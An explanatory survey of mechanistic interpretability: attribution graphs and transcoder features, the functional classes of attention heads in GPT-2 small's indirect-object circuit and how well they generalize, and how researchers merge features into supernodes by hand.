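# Grouping the parts of large neural-network circuits into modules, supernodes and higher-level variables

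## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to coarse-grain one?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by breaking its computation into pieces a person can follow. Their main object of study is the circuit. A network's computation forms a graph whose nodes are intermediate quantities, with an edge from one quantity to another when the second depends on the first. A circuit is the part of this graph that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. In a large language model, a circuit can contain hundreds of nodes, too many to read, so researchers merge nodes into groups and describe how the groups affect each other. This is called coarse-graining, a term from physics, where it means describing a system by a few aggregate quantities instead of its many particles.

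The meaning of "circuit" has broadened over time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) traces the term to a definition in which the nodes were directions in a network's activation space and the edges were the weights between them. Later authors apply it to almost any subgraph of network components whose edges come from an attribution or an experiment. The choice of node determines how coarse the description is before anyone merges nodes.

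### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token.

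Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers add to the vector at each position. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much it takes from each position up to the current one, and uses these weights to add up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. GPT-2 small, the model that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyzes, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

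Every component adds to a common stream, so an early head can affect a late neuron without going through the layers in between. Circuits therefore have many long-range edges.

### Why neurons are hard to read, and what replaces them

Neurons often make poor nodes for a circuit because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts.

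The common remedy is to train an auxiliary model that re-expresses the activations. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which the auxiliary model takes an activation vector h, computes z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), where f is never negative, and outputs W_dec z + b_dec. Training pushes this output towards a target vector in the network while keeping most entries of z at zero. The entries of z are the features. There are many more features than entries in h, often 32 times as many, which leaves room for something close to one feature per concept. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes.

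A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. An autoencoder feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a signal from one feature to the next means going through all of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, argued that this produces either an intractably large circuit or one that mixes up what holds for a single input with what holds in general. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the whole layer, including its nonlinearity. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, whose features take input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 on average are active per token.

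Features can also respond to unrelated things. One that Ameisen and colleagues counted towards "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The case against neurons has also weakened. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds its graphs from raw MLP neurons, relying on an earlier finding that such circuits are about as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features. But Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on automated tests of interpretability, even after they had discarded weak neuron activations.

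### Interventions

A feature can be active on a prompt without the model using it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change an internal activation, let the rest of the computation run, and see whether the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They found active features for Dallas, Texas and capitals, and others that promote the word "Austin". They hypothesised that the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, in addition to any shortcut it may have memorised.

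Ablation removes a component. Here it would mean setting the Texas features to zero and checking whether "Austin" becomes less probable. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, ran this test on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using 100 questions of the same form, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. When they set the features for the middle step to zero, the probability of the right answer fell. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value, however, since later parts of a network may depend on a component's average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it and switched to mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of similar sentences.

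Steering scales an activation up or down. Patel and colleagues also doubled the activations of the same features, which made the right answer more probable whether or not the model had originally been correct. Lindsey and colleagues clamped groups of features to negative multiples of their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the features for saying "Austin", but hardly changed the features for saying a capital, and the model answered with a different state capital. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, the model's completions were not capitals. The reasons for using negative factors are more practical than principled. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often doesn't change the output meaningfully, and suspect that their features capture the mechanism incompletely.

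Patching replaces an activation with its value on another input. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This differs slightly from strict patching because the experimenters choose how strongly to activate the new features. Ameisen and colleagues often needed values well above a feature's typical activation.

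### How researchers build an attribution graph

The Dallas features come from an attribution graph, which describes the model's computation on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first run the model and substitute the transcoder's features for the neurons in every MLP layer. The substitution is imperfect, so they add error nodes, which hold the difference between the true MLP outputs and the transcoder's approximations. With these nodes, the substitute model exactly reproduces the original's activations and outputs on that prompt. The error nodes have no interpretation and no incoming edges.

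They then freeze the remaining nonlinearities at the values these took on the prompt: the attention patterns, and the denominators with which the network rescales the stream before each layer. What is left between one feature and the next is linear. If a source feature s has activation a_s, and w is the total weight along all linear routes from s to a target t, the edge from s to t has the value

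A(s → t) = a_s × w.

The input to a feature t, before its activation threshold is applied, is the sum of its incoming edges. If those edges are 3, 1.5 and −1, the input is 3.5, and each edge's value is the amount its source contributed.

The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate output tokens. A feature that is active at two positions counts as two nodes. At 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes and more than two million pairs of them, though only pairs in the right order can have an edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to one. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum A + A² + A³ + … adds up the strength of every path, direct or indirect, between any two nodes. This gives each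 node a score for its influence on the output. They keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

By their account, even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The size depends on the prompt and the threshold. On Gemma-2-2B, Patel and colleagues got about 585 features with a threshold of 70 per cent of the influence and between 40 and 80 with a threshold of 40 per cent.

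Because attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph accounts for the information that attention heads moved, but not for why they attended where they did. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt that ends in "Aunt" and continues with "Sally" because "Aunt Sally" occurs earlier, the graph led straight from the earlier "Sally" to the output and contained nothing about the match on "Aunt". Freezing also weakens some of the evidence from interventions. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed during these too, so arithmetic nearly guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on another will agree with the graph. The informative test is whether effects two or more steps away appear as predicted, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

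A graph of this kind also covers only one input. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### Merging nodes

Coarse-graining a graph requires a partition, which puts every node in exactly one group, and a rule for combining edges. Arora and colleagues write their supernodes as a partition {P_1, …, P_k} of the features in a circuit. The simplest rule sets the edge from group P to group Q to the sum of A(s → t) over every s in P and every t in Q.

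Take a graph with four nodes, in which a and b feed c and d:

| | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|
| from a | 2 | 1 |
| from b | 1 | 0 |

If a and b form one group and c and d form another, the four edges between the groups become one, with weight 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4. On this prompt the total is exact, because c receives 3 and d receives 1, which add up to the 4 that the first group sends.

The merged graph doesn't show how the weight was distributed among the original edges. Four edges of weight 1 would give the same total of 4, and so would one edge of weight 4 and three of weight 0. Ablating a reduces the total to 1 and leaves d with no input, whereas ablating b reduces the total by only 1 and doesn't affect d. Neither result can be predicted from the merged graph, which doesn't separate a from b. Edges with opposite signs can also cancel, so weights of +2 and −2 sum to zero and the merged graph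 shows no connection even though both edges have an effect.

The choice of partition matters as much as the sum. Suppose someone groups a with c, because the strongest edge, of weight 2, joins them, and b with d. That edge disappears inside the first group. The edge from a to d now runs from the first group to the second and the edge from b to c runs back, so the merged graph has a loop that the original did not.

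In practice researchers depart from this scheme in two ways. Instead of adding raw edges, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the edges into each node to sum to one, then average over the members of the receiving group, giving more weight to members that get most of their input from outside it. By that rule the edge in the example has weight 1 rather than 4, because c and d get all their input from a and b. The weight measures a share of the input, whereas the plain sum measures an amount. The published diagrams are also seldom partitions of the whole graph, because researchers leave out nodes they judge necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition problem.

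### Three things that go by the name of grouping

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found 26 attention heads that are mostly responsible for the completion and sorted them into seven classes by function, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the remaining name to the output. The heads are parts of the architecture, but assigning them to a functional class is a claim about what they do across a family of sentences, in this case ones generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

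A supernode is a group of nodes in an attribution graph, where each node is a feature at a particular position. Its members need only play a similar role on the prompt being analyzed, and they may have little in common on other text.

To find high-level variables, researchers work in the opposite direction. They start from a proposed algorithm, write it as a causal model with a few variables, and look for the part of the network that carries each one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as clustering low-level variables into sets and aligning the sets with the variables of the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also includes a map from each set's activations to values of the corresponding variable. The members of a set need not be whole heads or features. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, they are single dimensions of the network's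 hidden vectors. Researchers test the alignment with an interchange intervention, in which they replace a set's values with those it takes on a second input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

The Dallas prompt shows how a supernode can differ from a variable. The "Texas" supernode corresponds to one value of the variable "the state containing the city", which is Texas on one prompt and California on another. In the swapping experiment, Texas and California were separate sets of features. The result fits a model that has such a variable, but a group representing it would have to cover both values and so be larger than either supernode. One prompt is not enough to determine which features belong to that group.

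All three practices replace a description that is too long to read with a shorter one, so readers need to know how much of the model's behaviour the shorter one still predicts, especially after an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues say their manual grouping "likely loses information" and is "inherently somewhat subjective". The subjectivity is the harder problem. Addition works for any partition, including the one that put a loop in the four-node graph, so the fact that the sums work does not show whether a group exists in the network or is only a convenient description for researchers.

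## How were attention heads sorted into functional classes, and have the classes held up?

Wang and colleagues' classification of attention heads in GPT-2 small is the best known, and researchers still use it as a standard test case. They studied indirect-object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The four positions that matter in the prompt are the indirect object (IO, "Mary"), the first and second mentions of the subject (S1 and S2, "John"), and the last token (END), where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the indirect object's name minus the logit of the subject's name. Over 100,000 examples, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

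They proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm:

1. Identify all the names in the sentence.
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

### How path patching put heads into classes

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They paired each prompt with a copy containing three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. They ran the model on both and stored the activations, then reran the original prompt with one head's output taken from the copy and every other head held at its original value. Since the later heads are fixed, any change in the logit difference comes from that head's direct contribution to the output. To measure one head's effect on another, they let the change reach only the second head's input and ran the rest of the model as usual.

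The first pass identified five heads in the last three layers. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.) The first three attend from END to IO with an average weight of 0.59. To test what these heads write, Wang and colleagues passed the representation of a single name through each head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these three heads name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 passed the same test with the sign reversed, so they were called negative name movers.

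An attention head computes a query at the position it writes to and matches it against a key at each earlier position to get its attention weights. It then copies information, called the value, according to those weights. Wang and colleagues path-patched into the name movers' queries and found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which attend from END to S2. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1, so they named the four S-inhibition heads.

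These heads pass on two kinds of information: which name to avoid (the token signal) and which position to avoid (the position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts that reversed one or both. Let S_pos be 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and define S_tok likewise for the name, with 0 for a random name. The logit difference was then close to

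2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok.

When both are reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one.

The S-inhibition heads get this information from S2, where Wang and colleagues found a pair of duplicate-token heads, which attend from S2 to S1, and a pair of induction heads, which attend from S2 to the token after S1. In general, an induction head continues a repeated pattern. After A B … A, it attends to B and raises B's logit. It depends on previous-token heads, which write information about A into the position of B so that the second A can match it. In this circuit, though, the induction heads mostly supply a position. Patching altered position information into the duplicate-token and induction heads together reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the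 S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names while keeping the positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

The last class, the backup name movers, was a surprise. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over the copying. They put in this class the eight heads that belonged to no other class and whose effect after the knockout exceeded 2 per cent, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

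| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | What its output does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 | records which name came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | S2 | S1 | signals a repeated name and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | S2 | token after S1 | signals the same by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | turns the name movers away from S1 |
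| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | raises the logit of the name |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | names | lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies | copies a name once the name movers are gone |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are looser members, which Wang and colleagues called "fuzzy" because their attention also falls on other tokens.

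With everything outside the circuit ablated, the 26 heads keep 87 per cent of the logit difference. The circuit did worse on completeness, which requires it and the full model to still agree when researchers remove the same heads from both. The two agreed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time. But a greedy search found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so removing only one class at a time would have missed the failure.

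### Other circuits found by hand

In 2023, other researchers did the same for other behaviours. Hanna, Liu and Variengien described how GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year (the greater-than task), and Heimersheim and Janiak described how a four-layer transformer without MLPs completes Python docstrings. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues describe both studies, along with the indirect-object study, as explaining behaviour on narrow sets of inputs, and warn that hypotheses about components may not generalize to other inputs.

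Olsson and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it raises that token's logit. Random sequences have no grammar or subject matter, so the classification doesn't depend on a sentence template.

### The same heads in a second task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the classes also apply to a different task. They found all of the indirect-object classes again in the larger GPT-2 medium, but one behaved differently. In GPT-2 small the negative heads lower the logit of the right answer, whereas in GPT-2 medium the negative head 19.1 attends only to S2 and lowers the logit of the wrong answer, which makes it the most helpful head for the task.

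Merullo and colleagues' second task, Colored Objects, lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. Taking the most important 2 per cent of heads at each stage of path patching, they found 32 heads across the two circuits, 25 of them in both. The inhibition heads and the negative mover matter only in the names task. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads instead carry information about the question to the last position. When they stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from about 50 to 35 per cent, roughly what random choice among three colours would give.

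GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. The experimenters had to know which colours were wrong, so the gain is little evidence of what the model could do unaided. The stronger evidence for the class is that the downstream mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 per cent on average, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

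Circuits don't always overlap in this way. Merullo and colleagues note that, in GPT-2 small, the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the indirect-object circuit.

### What negative heads do on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues had speculated that negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7, on web text resembling GPT-2's training data, and described its behavior more generally as copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war".

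They supported this in three ways. First, they sampled from the 5 per cent of completions where the head mattered most, and 80 per cent of the sample fitted the description. Next they examined the head's weights. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that same token among the ten whose logits fall most, and for 95.7 per cent, a prediction of the token matches best with the token itself. Finally, they deleted everything the head does except these two operations. If D_part is the average change in the model's predictions after this deletion and D_full is the change after ablating the head's direct effect on the output completely, the share explained is

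1 − D_part / D_full,

which came to 76.9 per cent. The result concerns the head's direct effect on the output, which is where most of its influence on the model's loss lies.

Copy suppression also partly explains why the logit difference recovers after the name movers are ablated. With less copying to suppress, the negative heads subtract less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the recovery to the two negative heads. The backup heads contribute to the recovery by a different mechanism. They attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, and more to it when the name movers are gone. The signal that causes this change is only partly known, since removing the direction that represents the name from the backup heads' input leaves most of the effect in place.

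### Heads with more than one job

The idea that each attention head has a single role was in doubt before any of these circuits were described. *The heads hypothesis*, a 2021 study of the language model BERT, tested heads for each role separately, so one head could have several. It found that on average 70.9 per cent of the heads that follow syntactic relations also attend to neighbouring words.

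Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) made the broadest survey of the heads in GPT-2 small, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers, and for each of the 144 heads they inspected the ten features that the head contributes to most. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different jobs. The estimate rests on human judgement of ten features per head, but they checked one case without the autoencoders. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers, also seemed to copy digits from earlier in the text and to complete the strings of characters at the end of shortened web links. They built a dataset for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time, and removing 10.2 reduced performance the most on both.

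Kissane and colleagues also found differences within a class. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both perform induction, but 5.1 does so mainly when at least two tokens in a row match the earlier passage. When they altered real examples so that only one token matched, 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43.

Their third result concerns the position signal. Wang and colleagues had not established what it encodes, though they expected it to depend mainly on the distance between S1 and S2. Three features in layer 5 suggested that it instead encodes whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction layers at S2 with those from prompts that had different names, extra text at the start and a different distance between S1 and S2, but had the repeated name on the same side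 of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of the logit difference. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 per cent. So the signal depends on the wording of the template, which always joins the two names with "and".

Other methods have also found heads with more than one function. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a series, such as the next number, and also completes acronyms, copies earlier tokens and favours numbers greater than an earlier one. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) infers a head's function from its weights, without running any prompts. It identifies all three name movers as heads that copy names and both negative name movers as heads that suppress them, and it finds that each of the five implements many other relations.

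*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports the least tidy results, from a census of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. The census sorts each head's attention on 100 stretches of text into twelve operations according to the token it lands on. It excludes attention to "sink" tokens, where a head puts its weight when it has nothing to contribute. Almost every head mixes several operations, and for the median head the most common one accounts for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. A rare operation with a large effect would look small in this count, so each head could still have one important job on a given task.

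### Changing the prompt

If GPT-2 small follows the three-step algorithm, it should fail when both names are repeated, because removing duplicates leaves no name to output. Wang and colleagues tested this and found that the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on 200 prompts that mention the IO name twice and 200 that mention it three times. They then used path patching to find a new circuit for each kind of prompt. The table gives the average logit differences.

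| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO name once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| IO name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| IO name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain, by a factor of more than two in the last row. Nainani and colleagues traced this to mean ablation, which removes every path outside the circuit and leaves S2 as the only repeated name with a path into the duplicate-token heads. The ablation therefore helps the circuit identify the name it should avoid. S-inhibition head 8.6 strongly favours S2 in the isolated circuit, whereas in the full model it divides its attention about equally between S2 and the second IO.

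The new circuits use the same 26 heads and add edges from the repeated IO names, 10 for the first kind of prompt and 20 for the second, so their edge overlap with the original circuit is 92 and 85 per cent. The heads kept their general functions, but "S-inhibition" proved too narrow a name because these heads inhibit whichever name repeats. That includes the right answer, which is why the model does worse on such prompts. Nainani and colleagues call them inhibition heads. The three-step algorithm, however, doesn't describe how the model handles these prompts.

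In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) look at what each head responds to and trace a separate circuit for every prompt. They split the matrix that determines a head's attention into simple directions and measure how much each earlier component contributes along each direction to the head's attention on a particular pair of tokens. They then remove the largest contributions one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that drove the head, and the method repeats from the components that sent them.

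In GPT-2 small the circuits fell into two clean clusters, according to whether the IO or the subject comes first. Both use name mover 9.9, but its input signals in the two clusters point in partly opposite directions. When the IO comes second, four heads mark it with a feature that Franco and colleagues' automatic labelling describes as the second item in a parallel pair. When it comes first, 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. This fits the finding about "and". In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits clustered by the wording of the sentence instead. In a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts shared components but used partly different signals. The labels come from a language model, and by Franco and colleagues' test 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, so the descriptions are less certain than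 the clusters. Still, the study suggests that a head's class can describe fairly well what the head does with a token but leave out how it finds that token.

### Sorting heads automatically

Most automatic methods turn the criteria for the hand-made classes into scores. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) counts a head as a name mover if it has a large direct effect on the output and a copy score above 10 per cent, and applies similar rules to the other classes. To check whether a model runs the same algorithm at different sizes and points in training, it measures the share of the total effect at each stage of the circuit that comes from heads meeting these rules. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scores every head in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B, for duplicate-token, previous-token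 and induction behaviour, and tests whether comparing the heads' weights can recover the same classes. Such scores can identify more members of a known class in a new model, but they can't show that the list of classes is right.

Other methods derive more of the structure from data. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) trains a classifier on head outputs to link heads to broad cognitive functions, and allows one head to serve several functions and one function to use several heads. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) uses gradients instead of intervening on each head individually. This takes less than 4 per cent of the compute, which made it possible to cover 50 phenomena across four models. Some heads helped with several relations between words.

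*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) makes a criticism that applies to much of this work. It says that researchers typically choose a set of tasks, find the heads that matter for them, and name the heads after the task or the pattern they showed on it, so the names are better evidence about the tasks than about the heads.

### Which classes hold up

Copy suppression has the best support, at least for head 10.7, because the evidence covers ordinary text and includes an ablation that tests the proposed mechanism. The same head scores highest in GPT-2 small on a test with repeated random tokens, where it lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would raise. Copy suppression replaced a label based on one prompt template, and it explains the old observations and many others.

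Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads also behave as their names suggest outside the original prompts. On random tokens, Wang and colleagues found that heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token more than any other heads, 0.1 and 3.0 are among the top three for duplicates, and 5.5 and 6.9 are among the top five for induction. The fuzzy duplicate-token head 0.10 failed this test. These scores measure only attention, but Nainani and colleagues, using path patching, and Kissane and colleagues, using altered examples, also ran interventions on other inputs. Induction heads are the least uniform of the three classes, since they need different amounts of matching text and can pass on a position instead of a prediction.

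The name mover and S-inhibition classes hold up if they are given broader labels. Interventions in the Colored Objects experiment show that inhibition heads steer mover heads when the candidates are colours, so "mover" and "inhibition" apply beyond the original template. The "name" and "S" (subject) parts of the labels don't generalize, and neither does the account of the signal that directs the movers' attention.

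The label "backup name mover" largely reflects one experiment. Wang and colleagues gave it to eight heads based on how they behaved on one family of prompts after an ablation, and even there the heads differ: four resemble name movers, two copy both names, one prefers the subject, and one attends to S2 and writes negatively. Researchers nevertheless use the list as ground truth. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores its method for finding backup heads by how well it recovers these eight, so a method could lose points for finding a real backup head that fell just under Wang and colleagues' 2 per cent threshold.

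## How do researchers group features into supernodes by hand?

A model has a fixed set of attention heads, so once researchers have sorted them into classes, they can study the same heads on other text. A new attribution graph, however, usually contains features that the analyst has never seen, so researchers group features again for every graph. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method and illustrate it with an acronym example.

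Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". Three features in the graph are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, which could matter on other text. Here only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore merged them into one supernode called "Digital".

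After they treated the other features in the same way, the graph had three main paths, one each for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. These feed both the "say DAG" features and the output itself. Supernodes for being inside an acronym, and for an acronym that already starts with N, also raise the output's logit. "National" contributes very little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph leaves out.

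### From a pruned graph to a diagram

The analyst starts from the pruned graph. For a similar prompt about an "International Advanced Security Group", the default pruning threshold left 55 nodes, a looser one left 236, and a stricter one left 27. The analyst opens each node in an interactive viewer and labels it. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

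Features near the graph's input and output are the easiest to label, because many early-layer features respond to particular tokens and many late-layer features promote particular tokens. Features in the middle are more abstract, so analysts may also look at which features they connect to. A middle feature's label can therefore depend on the same edges that the finished diagram is meant to explain.

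The analyst then picks out the nodes that seem to matter and merges those with the same role. Ameisen and colleagues merge features that are active in similar contexts, have similar links to input or output tokens, or have similar edges, depending on "the facet which is important for the claim we are making about ...". They also generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

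The rule about signs prevents opposing weights, such as +2 and −2, from adding up to no connection. It can also separate features that look alike. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a late-layer feature that makes the model less likely to output "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next token. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. The feature concerns the same word as the "say Austin" features but has the opposite effect, so the rule excludes it from their group.

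Since a node is a feature at one position, the analyst must also decide whether to merge the nodes of a feature that is active on several neighbouring tokens. Lindsey and colleagues typically found that these nodes had similar edges, which is a reason to merge them. Hanna and colleagues didn't always merge a feature's nodes. In their published graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B, one feature in layer 20 belongs to the "Texas" supernode at the token "Dallas" but is ungrouped at the last token.

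Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping. They clustered features by the directions the features write into the residual stream, and by the matrix of edges in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. A likely reason is that a clustering algorithm applies one measure of similarity to the whole graph, whereas the analysts used different measures for different supernodes. Later pipelines use a language model to group the features. Patel and colleagues found that this worked about as well as human annotation on 15 graphs.

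### Features that fit only in part

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the "Michael Jordan" supernode contains features sensitive to the name "Michael", a first-layer feature for the two-word name, features for other celebrities, and some polysemantic features, including one that responds more strongly to "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues accept a polysemantic feature if one of its facets is relevant to the prompt.

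A feature with a single clear meaning can also fit its supernode only in part. One of the Texas features in Lindsey and colleagues' graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning has little to do with finding the state's capital, but it could matter more on a question about Texan courts. The label "Texas" describes what the grouped features share on this prompt, and they might need to be in separate groups on another.

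### Why there are so many similar features

Ameisen and colleagues argue that a single feature is often best understood as part of one component of the mechanism, and that a supernode captures that component more completely. To test how general single features are, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Features also became less general as the transcoder got larger.

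This is called feature splitting. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for US cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles. Smaller transcoders might have broader features, but they would capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe merging features by hand as an ad-hoc way around the problem.

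Other duplicates come from repetition across layers. With transcoders trained separately for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. One explanation is that the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information to stop it from becoming too small relative to the rest. A cross-layer transcoder collapses this path into features in layer 1, which does some of the grouping before the analyst begins. But it also removes interactions between features. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this.

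A supernode can reunite the pieces of a single unit of the model that the transcoder has split, but it can also hide several partial mechanisms that the model really uses. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues describe a case where they could not tell which was happening. Models appear to find a rhyme for "bent" using features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for "-ent" itself. The model may be combining several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split up a single one.

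### Testing a supernode

Researchers test a grouping by intervening on all of a supernode's members at once and comparing the effects with the arrows in the diagram. This is harder with cross-layer features because each one writes to the MLP outputs of many layers. If an experimenter added a feature's vectors at every layer while the model ran, some of the effect would be counted twice, because the outputs of later layers depend partly on those of earlier ones.

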